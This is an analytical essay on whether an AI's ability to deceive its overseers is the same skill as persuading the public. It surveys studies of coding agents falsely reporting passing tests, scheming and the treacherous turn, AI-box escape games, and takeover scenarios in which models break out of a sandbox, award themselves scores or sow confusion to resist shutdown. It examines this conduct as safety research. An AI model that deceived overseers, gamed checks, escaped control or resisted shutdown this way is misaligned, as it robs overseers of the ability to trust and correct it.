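# Lying to Overseers and Persuading the Public: One AI Capability or Two?

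## The two abilities, and what it would mean for them to be one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, affect the world mostly by producing text that people read and believe. AI safety researchers worry that a model could deceive its overseers, the people and systems that check what an AI does and can correct, restrict or stop it. They also worry that a model could sway large audiences, for instance before an election. Researchers disagree about how closely these two abilities are related. Some treat both as social influence, some regard escaping oversight as concealment and therefore a different skill, and some think general ability, inclination and access matter more than either.

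A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on its own, could lie to the developer overseeing it. After fixing a bug, it might report that a failing test passed, and the developer would ship the code. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar case in a staged scenario at an ed-tech company. A release owner will switch on a new feature for 40,000 students if she is told in a note that the tests pass. An engineer has made a failing test pass by loosening it to accept either of two answers instead of one. The model writing the note noticed the loosened test but still told her that the tests had not changed.

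A similar model could be instructed to argue to a million voters for a reform of farm subsidies. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran a much smaller version of this in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a side to argue for, and others read cards slanted toward the same side. On questions of public policy, the conversations shifted beliefs more than the cards did.

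| | Developer and monitoring software | A million voters |
|---|---|---|
| Size of audience | A few people and some programs | Very large |
| Suspicion | High, if they are doing their job | Varies; few expect the AI to have a hidden aim |
| What they can check | Files, command logs, test results | Public facts, but rarely the AI's instructions |
| How often the AI may fail | Perhaps never | Most of the time |
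| What counts as success | One false belief survives and nobody looks further | Some share of the audience moves |

Real overseers are often less alert than the table suggests. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers increasingly hand over a task and come back to a report, which may be all they read. But the agent's work is logged, so overseers can check the report against the log. A detector the researchers built to do this caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their sample, compared with 60% when they simply asked the same underlying model to find such claims.

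Suppose an agent needs three false claims to get past a check that misses 13% of them. If the misses are independent, it succeeds about twice in a thousand attempts ($0.13^3 \approx 0.002$). An AI that was trying to hide something would probably succeed more often, since the agents in that sample had no detector to evade. But a campaigner who fails with 98% of a million voters still persuades 20,000 people, so the campaigner's task allows far more failure than the agent's.

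### Persuading, deceiving and hiding

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether the content is true or false. In 2025, for example, Lin and colleagues ran experiments with voters in the US, Canada and Poland. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary of the results, the AI systems persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the target's reasoning, though philosophers have not settled on a definition. According to *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists say that manipulation bypasses reason, while others describe it as trickery or as pressure. Manipulation need not be hidden, since people usually notice guilt trips, a standard example.

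An agent lies when it states something it believes is false so that someone else will believe it. Deception is deliberately causing or maintaining a false belief in someone, by lying or by other means. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains that a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deception has to succeed. So if an agent knowingly submits a false test report and nobody believes it, the agent has lied without deceiving anyone.

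One can also deceive without lying. One coding task in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, was meant to induce deception. The agent found the bug and wrote in its working notes that the implementation was incomplete and that it had changed no files. It then reported "All tests passing." That was true of the tests it could see, which did not exercise the broken part, but anyone reading the report would assume the agent had fixed the bug.

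Concealment is keeping someone from learning a fact. It may involve saying something false, but it doesn't require words. The encyclopedia's example is hiding a section of the newspaper so that someone doesn't find out about an earthquake. An AI agent could conceal something by deleting a log file. Philosophers disagree about whether concealment is deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan called it "negative deception", but James Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues that keeping people ignorant is different from making them mistaken.

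A harder case comes from Thomas Carson's book *Lying and Deception*. A tax adviser knows of an exemption her client could claim and does not mention it. Carson calls this deception because the client expects to be told about such things. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the client's expectation does not show that the adviser intended to plant a false belief. A coding agent is in roughly the same position as the adviser, since the developer expects its report to mention failures. Leaving one out is therefore closer to deception than hiding the newspaper is, although the reviewer's question about intention applies even more strongly to the agent.

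Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, proposes a way to distinguish deliberate deceit from output that only looks deceitful. The paper imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether it trades on insider information and another to decide whether it admits it. A quarter of the time, the program announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like deceit, but the program doesn't choose the cover-up because of its effect on anyone. The proposed test compares denying a trade that happened, which protects the gains, with admitting to a trade that never happened, which earns nothing. If a model tends to choose the falsehood mainly when it protects gains, the advantage of misleading people is probably part of what drives the choice.

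This matters when reading the statistics. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports by coding agents, but they counted such claims regardless of cause, and some of the mistakes they describe are as simple as miscounting a to-do list. The scoring rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) is stricter and excludes ordinary errors, arguing for a position, and openly declining to disclose something. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs, with or without a goal behind it. It also surveys 50 benchmarks and finds that all of them test for made-up content, 18% test for omission, and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading. We can therefore learn little from a typical deception score about reports like the one in *DecepEval*.

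Definitions don't settle whether a model that is good at lying to its overseers will also be good at persuading the public. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation and manipulation as a kind of persuasion, so for them a false report to a developer counts as persuasion. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, list deception separately from persuasion and manipulation. Deleting a log is hard to classify as persuasion under any definition, because it communicates nothing to anyone.

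### Being able to and being inclined to

A model's capability is what it can do when it tries or is made to try, and its propensity is how often it does something without being told to. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 proposal was based on the same distinction, with one set of tests for whether a model could cause extreme harm and another for whether it would.

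*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports on fourteen set-ups of coding agents, each given small jobs with a tempting shortcut that would make the work look finished. In 12 runs each, most set-ups never took the shortcut and then claimed the job was done. This is useful to set against the 37% figure, but it covers one fairly blatant behaviour in small staged projects, whereas Yang and colleagues looked at every claim in reports from real work. With only 12 runs, a count of zero is also compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate as high as 22%, assuming the runs are independent. And nobody had asked these agents to mislead anyone, so the result is evidence about their inclination to do so and gives no hint of how well they could.

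The reverse inference also fails. When a prompt gives a model a goal it can achieve only by deceiving, success shows that the model can deceive. Shkolnikov stresses that this is different from the model choosing to deceive on its own.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make the difference mathematical. In the usual model of a capability, the chance of success on a task is

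$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task and $a$ how sharply success depends on the gap between them. More ability never hurts. Propensities are different, because one can have too much or too little. So they multiply two such curves,

$$P \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

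where $\theta$ is now the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when it lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), and both a timid chooser and a reckless one will miss it. In their experiments, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. The traits they tested were mild ones such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so this is evidence about measurement in general and not about deception. They do make one remark that bears directly on persuasion: a skilled communicator with little tendency to manipulate may do worse at persuasion tasks. A low score can be reluctance.

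Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's inclination to manipulate can change without a significant change in its ability to persuade. When they told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. Yet they found no significant difference in how far the two versions moved people on that topic, so counting manipulative tactics is evidently a poor way to measure persuasive power.

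If a persuasion test measures what a model can do when instructed, and a deception test measures what it does unprompted, a low correlation between the results doesn't show whether persuasion and deception rely on the same ability. Better tests would help, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of evaluating capabilities and propensities as not fully mature, and current tests as insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

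### Four meanings of "shared"

People who say that two abilities are "really the same" may have any of four claims in mind, and different evidence bears on each.

The weakest is that scores rise and fall together: models that persuade the public well also tend to deceive overseers well. The trouble is that better models are better at nearly everything. Suppose that scores for persuasion ($P$) and for deceiving overseers ($D$) correlate at 0.64 across models, and that each correlates at 0.8 with general ability ($G$). The correlation that remains after allowing for general ability is

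$$r_{PD\cdot G} = \frac{r_{PD} - r_{PG}\,r_{DG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{PG}^2)(1-r_{DG}^2)}} = \frac{0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.8}{0.36} = 0.$$

A link that looked strong has disappeared. A sizeable remaining link would be evidence for a shared ability specific to influence. A remaining link near zero would be evidence against it, as would a set of models that persuade very well but are very bad at fooling monitors.

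The claim that the two abilities are the same could also mean that training a model in one ability improves the other. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model to persuade people, train another for just as long on something unrelated, and compare how well they mislead an overseer. If the copy trained to persuade does better, that is evidence that the abilities are shared; if it has become much more persuasive but no better at misleading overseers, that is evidence against. It would be worth running the reverse experiment too, training a copy to mislead overseers and testing its persuasiveness, since the benefit might go only one way. Training might make a model more willing to deceive without making it better at deceiving, so the comparison should be between the two copies' best efforts when instructed to deceive.

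The claim that both abilities use the same internal machinery is harder to establish. Shi and colleagues expect a strategically deceptive model to represent internally what the recipient believes and what the model would gain by misleading them. A model arguing with a voter presumably also has to represent the voter's beliefs, so overlap is plausible. If researchers found and disabled that representation, and both abilities collapsed while unrelated ones such as arithmetic survived, that would be strong evidence for shared machinery. If only one ability collapsed, that would be evidence against it. Similar internal activity during both tasks would be much weaker evidence, because the activity might not contribute to either result.

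Finally, both abilities might need the same component skills. *AI Deception* (2025) lists persuasion as a component of deception, alongside the use of software tools. Shevlane and colleagues break deception down into making believable false statements, predicting how a lie will affect a person, and keeping track of what to withhold. Predicting how a person will react is also useful to a campaigner. Keeping track of what to withhold seems to matter far more to an agent whose every command is logged. To test the claim, researchers could measure the components separately and check whether weakness in the same ones impairs both tasks. A shared component would count only if most other tasks do not need it, which rules out general skills such as reading and writing.

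One of these claims can be true while another is false. Two abilities might share most of their components and still produce very different scores, because a single hard component, such as knowing what the monitor can see, limits one of them. Or scores on both might rise together for years without training in one improving the other, because developers improve everything with each release.

Which claim is true affects which tests and safeguards developers need. Persuasion tests with human participants are slow and expensive, so it would be convenient if a high score were also evidence that a model could mislead its overseers. This would require persuasion and deception scores to track each other, and closely enough that a low persuasion score is also evidence that the model is poor at deception. A single safeguard would cover both abilities only if they shared machinery or training effects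 carried over, so that making a model worse at manipulating voters also made it worse at fooling a monitor. Otherwise, developers need separate defences, such as checking an agent's reports against its logs to catch lies to overseers and limiting mass political messaging to protect voters.

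## The case that both are one skill of influencing minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six "superpowers" that an AI could use to take control of the world. One of them, social manipulation, covers recruiting human supporters, persuading gatekeepers to let a confined AI out, and persuading states to adopt some course of action. Bostrom therefore treats persuading a gatekeeper and persuading a government as uses of the same ability.

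Bostrom sorted abilities by what they would let an AI do, and he was thinking of an AI far more capable than the agents around it. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, AIs might have very different skill profiles, but strength in one area could produce strength in another. An AI that was very good at AI research could, for instance, build its own social skills. Gaps between skills would matter less for a system that can fill them, and probably matter more for the models that companies sell today. The summary also lists escaping human control as a use of hacking, so even in Bostrom's scheme an AI could escape its overseers without influencing anybody. His "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop, depends more on the AI hiding its intentions than on persuading people.

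### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, had already tried the gatekeeper part of the idea in 2002. In his AI-box games, one person plays an AI that can communicate only by text, and another plays a gatekeeper who has decided to keep it confined. They talk for at least two hours, and the AI player pays a small sum if the gatekeeper holds out. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July, with $20 at stake. Both gatekeepers let him out. *AI-Box Experiment*, a short history of the games, lists five, of which the AI player won three and the gatekeeper won two.

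Yudkowsky argued that if a human can talk overseers into the one thing they had resolved not to do, an AI much smarter than people could presumably do it more often. His argument fits Bostrom's category well.

But under Yudkowsky's rules, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree, and he has refused to explain how he won. His reason was that readers who saw how a gatekeeper lost would tell themselves it would never have worked on them. The secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing which skill he used to win. He may have out-argued the gatekeepers or worn them down. A gatekeeper may also have given in partly because a win for the AI player would draw attention to the dangers of AI, which would hardly motivate a real guard. These possibilities have very different implications for whether the same player could win over a million voters.

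The sample is also tiny. With three wins in five games, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who wanted to use confinement on advanced AI and said they could not imagine how an AI would persuade them to release it. He describes the results as strictly anecdotal. Other people have since reported similar outcomes, including Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and a losing gatekeeper, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Success therefore does not depend on Yudkowsky personally, although players who win are probably more eager to write about it.

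Full transcripts would still be evidence about persuasion only. The AI player may lie freely, but does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or by getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. When the gatekeeper runs a test, the AI player decides the result, even if the test consists of reading the AI's source code. A gatekeeper who cannot check anything is in a worse position than most voters, and it would not be surprising if the same talents worked on both gatekeepers and voters. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI player could also win by passing off a "Trojan Horse" gift, with a third party as judge. He also suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers. These variants would have come closer to comparing persuasion with deception.

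### Deception as persuasion by definition

Akbulut and colleagues define trickery as a form of persuasion. Under their definitions, an agent that lies to a developer about its test results is trying to persuade her.

Counting deception as a form of persuasion doesn't mean that both use the same skill. Suppose a persuasion test has 100 tasks, five of which require deceiving a vigilant listener. A model that succeeds at 90% of the other tasks and none of those five will score about 86%, so a high score doesn't show whether a model can deceive.

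*AI Deception* reverses the nesting and treats persuasion as one of the tools of deception. The survey's definition of deception also covers cases where the deceived party is an evaluation system. A coding model that alters the unit tests so that its work passes has deceived the evaluation in this sense, even though a grading script has no mind to influence. The two definitions would therefore establish different shared skills, if definitions could establish shared skills at all.

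In one condition of their experiment, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a covert goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant, then measured how much it influenced people. They therefore treat persuasion as something that can be studied without deception, at least to the extent that the model obeyed.

### What a speaker has to know about a listener

A better argument is that the two tasks, described in general terms, require the same steps. A campaigner talking to a farmer about subsidies has to work out what the farmer believes, predict how a given remark will affect that belief, and adjust when he says he is worried about his income. An agent lying about a failing test has to work out what the developer already knows, predict whether "all tests pass" will satisfy her, and have an answer ready when she asks which tests it ran.

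Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to represent other people's beliefs and mental states. In the usual test, a child hears a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and someone moves the marble to a box while she is gone. A child who says Sally will look in the basket seems to understand that she has a false belief.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, who introduced tests of this kind in 1983, also took deceptive action as a sign of theory of mind. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models*, deliberately misleading someone requires planning for that person to hold a false belief, and nobody can do that without understanding that others can have false beliefs. This reasoning applies only to deliberate deception, since a moth with markings like an owl's eyes may fool birds without representing anything about them.

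Keller and Eisenmann also describe a 2024 experiment by Thilo Hagendorff, with a scenario in which a burglar asks where an expensive item is. GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to a different room, while an older GPT-3 model failed to deceive even in simple scenarios. Keller and Eisenmann add that the improvement might have come from memorising more text, so a right answer is weaker evidence of theory of mind in a model than it would be in a child.

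Theory of mind also seems to help with persuasion, at least in children. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) cites research by Candida Peterson, Virginia Slaughter and Henry Wellman, who linked persuasion skills to theory of mind in children with and without delays in developing it. In tasks like theirs, a child has to pick the argument that suits what a listener believes and wants. So the case for a shared component is reasonably good for humans, and two experiments from 2026 tested parts of that case in language models.

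Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models could give others particular beliefs without talking to them. A model might have to make Liam believe that Ava was in the break room when she was somewhere else. It could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, and the characters believed what they saw. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants.

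Slater and colleagues consider agents that mislead people through the evidence they leave behind. For instance, an agent could frame another agent for its own misconduct by making misleading evidence easy to find and suppressing the rest. Their result supports the idea that models can take someone's beliefs into account when planning, and that this would help them deceive overseers. It also shows that this ability can work without rhetoric.

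However, a model can do well at one of the steps that looked so similar above and poorly at another. On the tasks that involved a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 84% of questions about who believed what, but produced those beliefs only 34% of the time. For GPT-5, the figures were 77% and 80%. False beliefs were also harder to produce than true ones, with Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success about a sixth as high. To give Liam a true belief, the model only has to let him see something, but to give him a false one, it must also control what he doesn't see. Deceiving an overseer involves this extra step, which persuading a voter with true facts often doesn't require. The tasks were also an easy setting for this step, since every character went wherever the model sent them and none was suspicious.

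Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested the link to persuasion. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, and the target is missing four. The target will prefer the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but a different one if it learns everything. So the persuader has to find out what the target knows and wants, reveal the right facts, and withhold others.

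In the first experiment the target was a program. It chose whatever best fitted its assigned preferences, ignored rhetoric, answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. These were the results:

| | OpenAI's o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader can see what the target knows and wants | 65% | 22% |
| Persuader has to find out by asking | 6% | 29% |

Disclosing facts at random would win up to about 10% of the time, so o3 did no better than chance when it had to ask. It asked the target fewer questions than the humans did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5).

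Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people, who played the same role with assigned preferences and a bonus for choosing well. In games where the persuader had to find out the target's state of mind, o3 won 51% and human persuaders won 34%. With only about 44 games on each side, o3's lead over humans could be luck, but its rise from 6% to 51% is too large to be chance. In a third experiment, the targets kept their own values and views. o3 again did better than human persuaders, significantly so when the persuaders could see some of the target's views in advance.

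Persuading people seems not to have required the ability that o3 failed to show against the program. Moore and colleagues suggest that rhetoric helped, and people probably also gave away more about themselves than the program did. This weakens the argument from theory of mind, because if a model can persuade people without much planning around their beliefs, a high persuasion score is poor evidence that it can do the planning that careful deception requires.

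Moore and colleagues accept that o3 might have failed for other reasons, such as weak multi-step planning or a poor fit with an unhelpful partner. o3 also dates from April 2025, and the later GPT-5 did well on Slater and colleagues' tasks. Someone who thinks persuasion and deception are one skill could also drop the claim that theory of mind links them. An agent might write a smooth, confident and false report without representing what the developer believes, and the developer might believe it anyway. On that version, both tasks draw on a convincing manner, and a good deal of research has examined how much manner helps human liars.

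### Are persuasive people better liars?

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, so liars fooled them slightly more often than not.

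These experiments typically use equal numbers of lies and truths, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the implications of this practice. Lies may be far less common in ordinary life. If one statement in ten were a lie and people judged lies and truths as accurately as in the experiments, only about 12% of the statements they called lies would be lies ($0.047/(0.047+0.351) \approx 0.12$). A model that gets a lie past an unaided person has therefore not shown much skill.

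Some people are much better than others at lying without being caught. *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* describes a meta-analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found that liars differ fairly consistently in how easily others catch them, with a reliability of 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Differences in how readily judges believe people were less consistent, with a reliability of 0.30. Demeanour seems to explain much of the difference between liars, and in one study it accounted for up to 98% of the variance in how accurately judges detected lies.

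Seeming competent probably helps as well. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of meta-analyses, reports a correlation of 0.59 between how incompetent someone seems and how deceptive people judge them to be. A competent manner would presumably help a campaigner too, which is the best support in this literature for a shared skill of being believable. However, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* also reports that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed.

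Direct comparisons of persuasiveness and lying are harder to find, but some studies look at social traits instead. Keating and Heltman (1994) describe evidence that socially dominant people are better at deceiving with their faces and bodies, and discuss a related 1983 study by Ronald Riggio and Howard Friedman that measured dominance with a questionnaire. Dominance is only loosely related to persuasiveness, and an AI that communicates in text has no face or body to control.

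Wright, Berry and Bird (2012), in *You can't kid a kidder*, measured lying skill more carefully. They put 51 adults into groups of five or six and asked each for opinions on topics such as banning smoking in public places. They then used cards to assign participants to defend either their real opinion or the opposite one for about 20 seconds, while the others judged whether they meant it. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

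The researchers scored players with a measure from signal detection theory,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of lies that a judge calls lies, $F$ is the share of truths that the judge wrongly calls lies, and $z$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Somebody who guesses scores 0. Bond and DePaulo's averages correspond to $z(0.47) - z(0.39) \approx 0.20$, and the players in this game averaged 0.24. Each player also received a score as a speaker, which shows how well everyone else could tell that player's lies from their truths. A good liar has a low one.

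The two scores had a correlation of −0.348, so people who were good at catching lies tended to be harder to catch. The relationship is modest, accounting for about 12% of the variance, and with 51 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to −0.57. Wright and colleagues infer that a general deception ability serves both lying and catching lies. They do not know what causes the relationship, but mention theory of mind, personality and experience as possible causes.

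The study found no link between lying skill and either empathy or IQ. If lying skill is in fact unrelated to IQ, that would suggest it is more than general intelligence. But only 31 of the players took the IQ test, and with so few people a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of intelligence.

*Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) again found a link between skill at lying and skill at detecting lies, but no sign that narcissists, psychopaths or Machiavellians lie better than other people. *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* (Dolan, 2025) describes newer research in which the link appeared in the general community but not among prisoners. Since the link does not appear in every group of people,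 it may not hold for language models either.

None of this evidence compares lying with persuading, though the game could have been used to do so. Speakers argued for or against things like a smoking ban, and the researchers asked listeners whether the speaker was sincere. They could also have asked whether the listeners had changed their minds about the issue. Based on indirect evidence, I would guess that people who do well on one question do somewhat better than average on the other, since composure and apparent competence should help with both.

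Even a strong correlation in humans would only partly carry over to AI. People practise lying and persuading in the same conversations from childhood, whereas a developer can train a model heavily for one and not the other. Human liars can also give themselves away by blushing or hesitating, signs that are absent from a coding agent's written report. Players in the 2012 game took 6.5 seconds on average to respond when they were about to lie and 4.6 when they were about to tell the truth, and they reported more guilt, anxiety and mental effort when lying. So a model automatically has much of what separates good human liars from bad ones. But the players lied about their opinions, which nobody could look up, while coding agents lie about files and test results. We can learn very little from the experiments on people about how to do that well.

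### Is the category too broad?

The main objection to the one-skill view is that "influencing minds" covers too much. Teaching a class, selling insurance and testifying in court all involve modelling a listener, predicting the effect of a statement and adapting to replies, but we don't usually conclude that a good insurance salesman would make a good teacher.

A simple example shows why a shared component may matter little. Suppose that a lie to an overseer succeeds only if the report is believable and also agrees with every record the overseer checks, and that a model has a 0.9 chance of meeting the first condition and a 0.2 chance of meeting the second. The lie then succeeds 18% of the time. Training that raises believability to 0.99 would raise the success rate only to about 20%. Persuasion and deception would both depend on believability, but improving it would help deception little because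 the lie would still usually conflict with the records.

The objection is much weaker when nobody checks the records. Many developers read only the agent's report, so whether a lie succeeds depends almost entirely on how believable it is. Even when a developer does check, an agent whose report contradicts the log might convince her that the logging software is faulty, or that she should switch off the check because it is slowing everyone down. Skill at persuasion would clearly help the agent do this, as it would with Bostrom's gatekeeper.

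The one-skill view is most plausible for overseers who decide by reading and talking, and least plausible for software that mechanically compares a report with a log. Language-model monitors fall in between, because they can check records but also read the agent's explanations, which might sway them.

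## The case that hiding from overseers is a different skill

The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's games knows from the start that the AI wants to get out. Many safety researchers worry more about overseers who never learn that there is anything to argue about. The AI succeeds if these overseers run their tests, like the results and carry on as planned. Skill at argument seems irrelevant to that task.

### Giving overseers no reason to act

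*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which researchers test an AI in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world. The AI cooperates, and it behaves better as it gets smarter. In this scenario, driverless vehicles and military robots have also become safer as they became smarter, so the researchers see every reason to let the AI out. Once the AI is strong enough, it stops cooperating and pursues its own goals, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

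The AI didn't have to persuade the researchers, because they already believed that smarter machines are safer. They had learned this from years of experience, whole industries had an interest in believing it, and the test results supported it. The AI only had to behave as a safe AI would and judge correctly when it could safely stop.

Bostrom also describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it does this by being helpful and earning money, and it hides nothing because it has not thought of a better way. Then it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. It now has a secret for the first time, and it has to keep the secret only while people could still stop it.

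Another of his cases is closer to persuasion. An AI that does not mind being shut down might malfunction in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who investigate think they have learned something valuable and put more trust in the next system, which has a similar goal. This AI has to predict what people will conclude, and it does change their beliefs, but it does so by staging an event, much as the models in Slater and colleagues' tasks gave characters false beliefs by moving things around.

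Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) develops a related scenario in far more detail. Scheming usually means secretly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. Carlsmith uses the word only for an AI that performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. An AI that wants a high training score as an end in itself is not a schemer in this sense, although it may also pretend to have better motives than it has.

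According to Carlsmith, a schemer needs situational awareness, the ability to discover and use facts about itself and its setting. Here, that means knowing that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. It also needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, the stretch of time over which training pushes it to do well, and it has to believe that scoring well now will help it gain power to pursue that goal. None of these requirements is an ability to persuade people.

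| | What the AI has to know or want | What it has to do | Whom it has to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treacherous turn | That it is too weak to win openly, and when this changes | Cooperate and do good work | Nobody, before it acts |
| Reassuring malfunction | What the engineers will conclude, and that its successor will share its goal | Fail in the right way | The engineers, through an event |
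| Carlsmith's scheming | That it is in training, what scores well, and a goal that outlasts the episode | Score well and watch for real opportunities | Nobody, unless people do the scoring |

The exception in the last cell is important because people score a lot of training. Carlsmith expects AIs trained on careless human feedback to fake good motives by default, since that feedback rewards it. Such an AI gets its score by making a good impression on someone, which is much more like persuasion than passing an automatic test is.

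Carlsmith's first example of hiding one's motives is a campaigning politician who professes to care deeply about a voter's pet issue. The politician is deceiving and persuading the voter in the same sentence. A schemer whose developer asks about its goals would presumably say something similar, but it can give the same answer as an honest model and doesn't need to be any more eloquent. Eloquence matters for the politician because rivals are saying the same thing.

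A schemer also differs from a campaigner in having to do extra reasoning on top of its assigned work, which is one of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that training will produce schemers. It has to work out how a good score serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether it has a chance to escape. This may hurt its performance, and developers could increase the effect by putting models under time pressure or by making real chances to escape hard to tell from traps. A model told to argue for farm-subsidy reform doesn't need this extra reasoning, because arguing is its assigned work.

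Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model somewhat better than humans that understands its situation, has coherent goals and was trained with the standard methods of 2023. He says this number comes from his gut. He also doubts that playing along in training would protect a schemer's goals, since training might keep changing them anyway. These doubts don't affect the point about skill, because scheming could be rare and still need very little rhetoric.

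### Lying and persuasion in a takeover

Bostrom's and Carlsmith's scenarios mostly concern the period before an AI acts openly. Paul Christiano's 2026 Hinton Lectures, three talks given in Toronto between 9 and 11 November, covered both this period and what might follow it. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, as humans do today.

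In podcast host Rob Wiblin's introduction to the lectures, lying is a behavior that training encourages, while persuasion is mostly a useful tool in a struggle for power. He summarizes the first lecture as arguing that training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. Politics and persuasion appear in the second lecture, along with hacking, robots and new weapons, as advantages that AIs would have in a conflict with humanity. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) also reports manipulation campaigns alongside such advantages.

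Christiano's main example of the early stage is a real incident from July 2026, retold in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026). OpenAI was testing new models in a sandbox, and the models found that cheating was the fastest way to finish their tasks but realised they would lose points if the evaluators caught them. They got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, to learn more about how OpenAI was assessing them. Within a week they had control of parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high scores.

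The models in this account never persuade anyone of anything, which supports the view that persuasion is unnecessary at this stage. The account gives less support to the view that hiding is a separate skill, because the models relied mostly on hacking, and wanting to avoid being caught is a motive, not a skill. According to Wiblin's summary, the incident followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences, neither of which is a matter of skill, were that the models did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

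Christiano describes a full takeover in which an AI gains control of a company, spreads through the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, in a process that snowballs. Before that, it would prefer people to be distracted, or fewer of them to be paying attention. So in this scenario, the AI benefits first from people's inattention and only later from their support.

Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that in an open conflict, an AI could recruit allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, it could also create so much confusion that ordinary people couldn't tell whether the problem was caused by AI itself or by a government or tech company misusing it.

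The AI in this example addresses the whole public, but it wants to keep people from finding out who is responsible. By the definitions used so far, that is concealment, even though the AI might achieve it by telling different groups different persuasive stories. The example does not fit neatly with matching hiding to overseers and persuasion to the public, and it shows that the size of the audience is a poor guide to which skill an AI is using.

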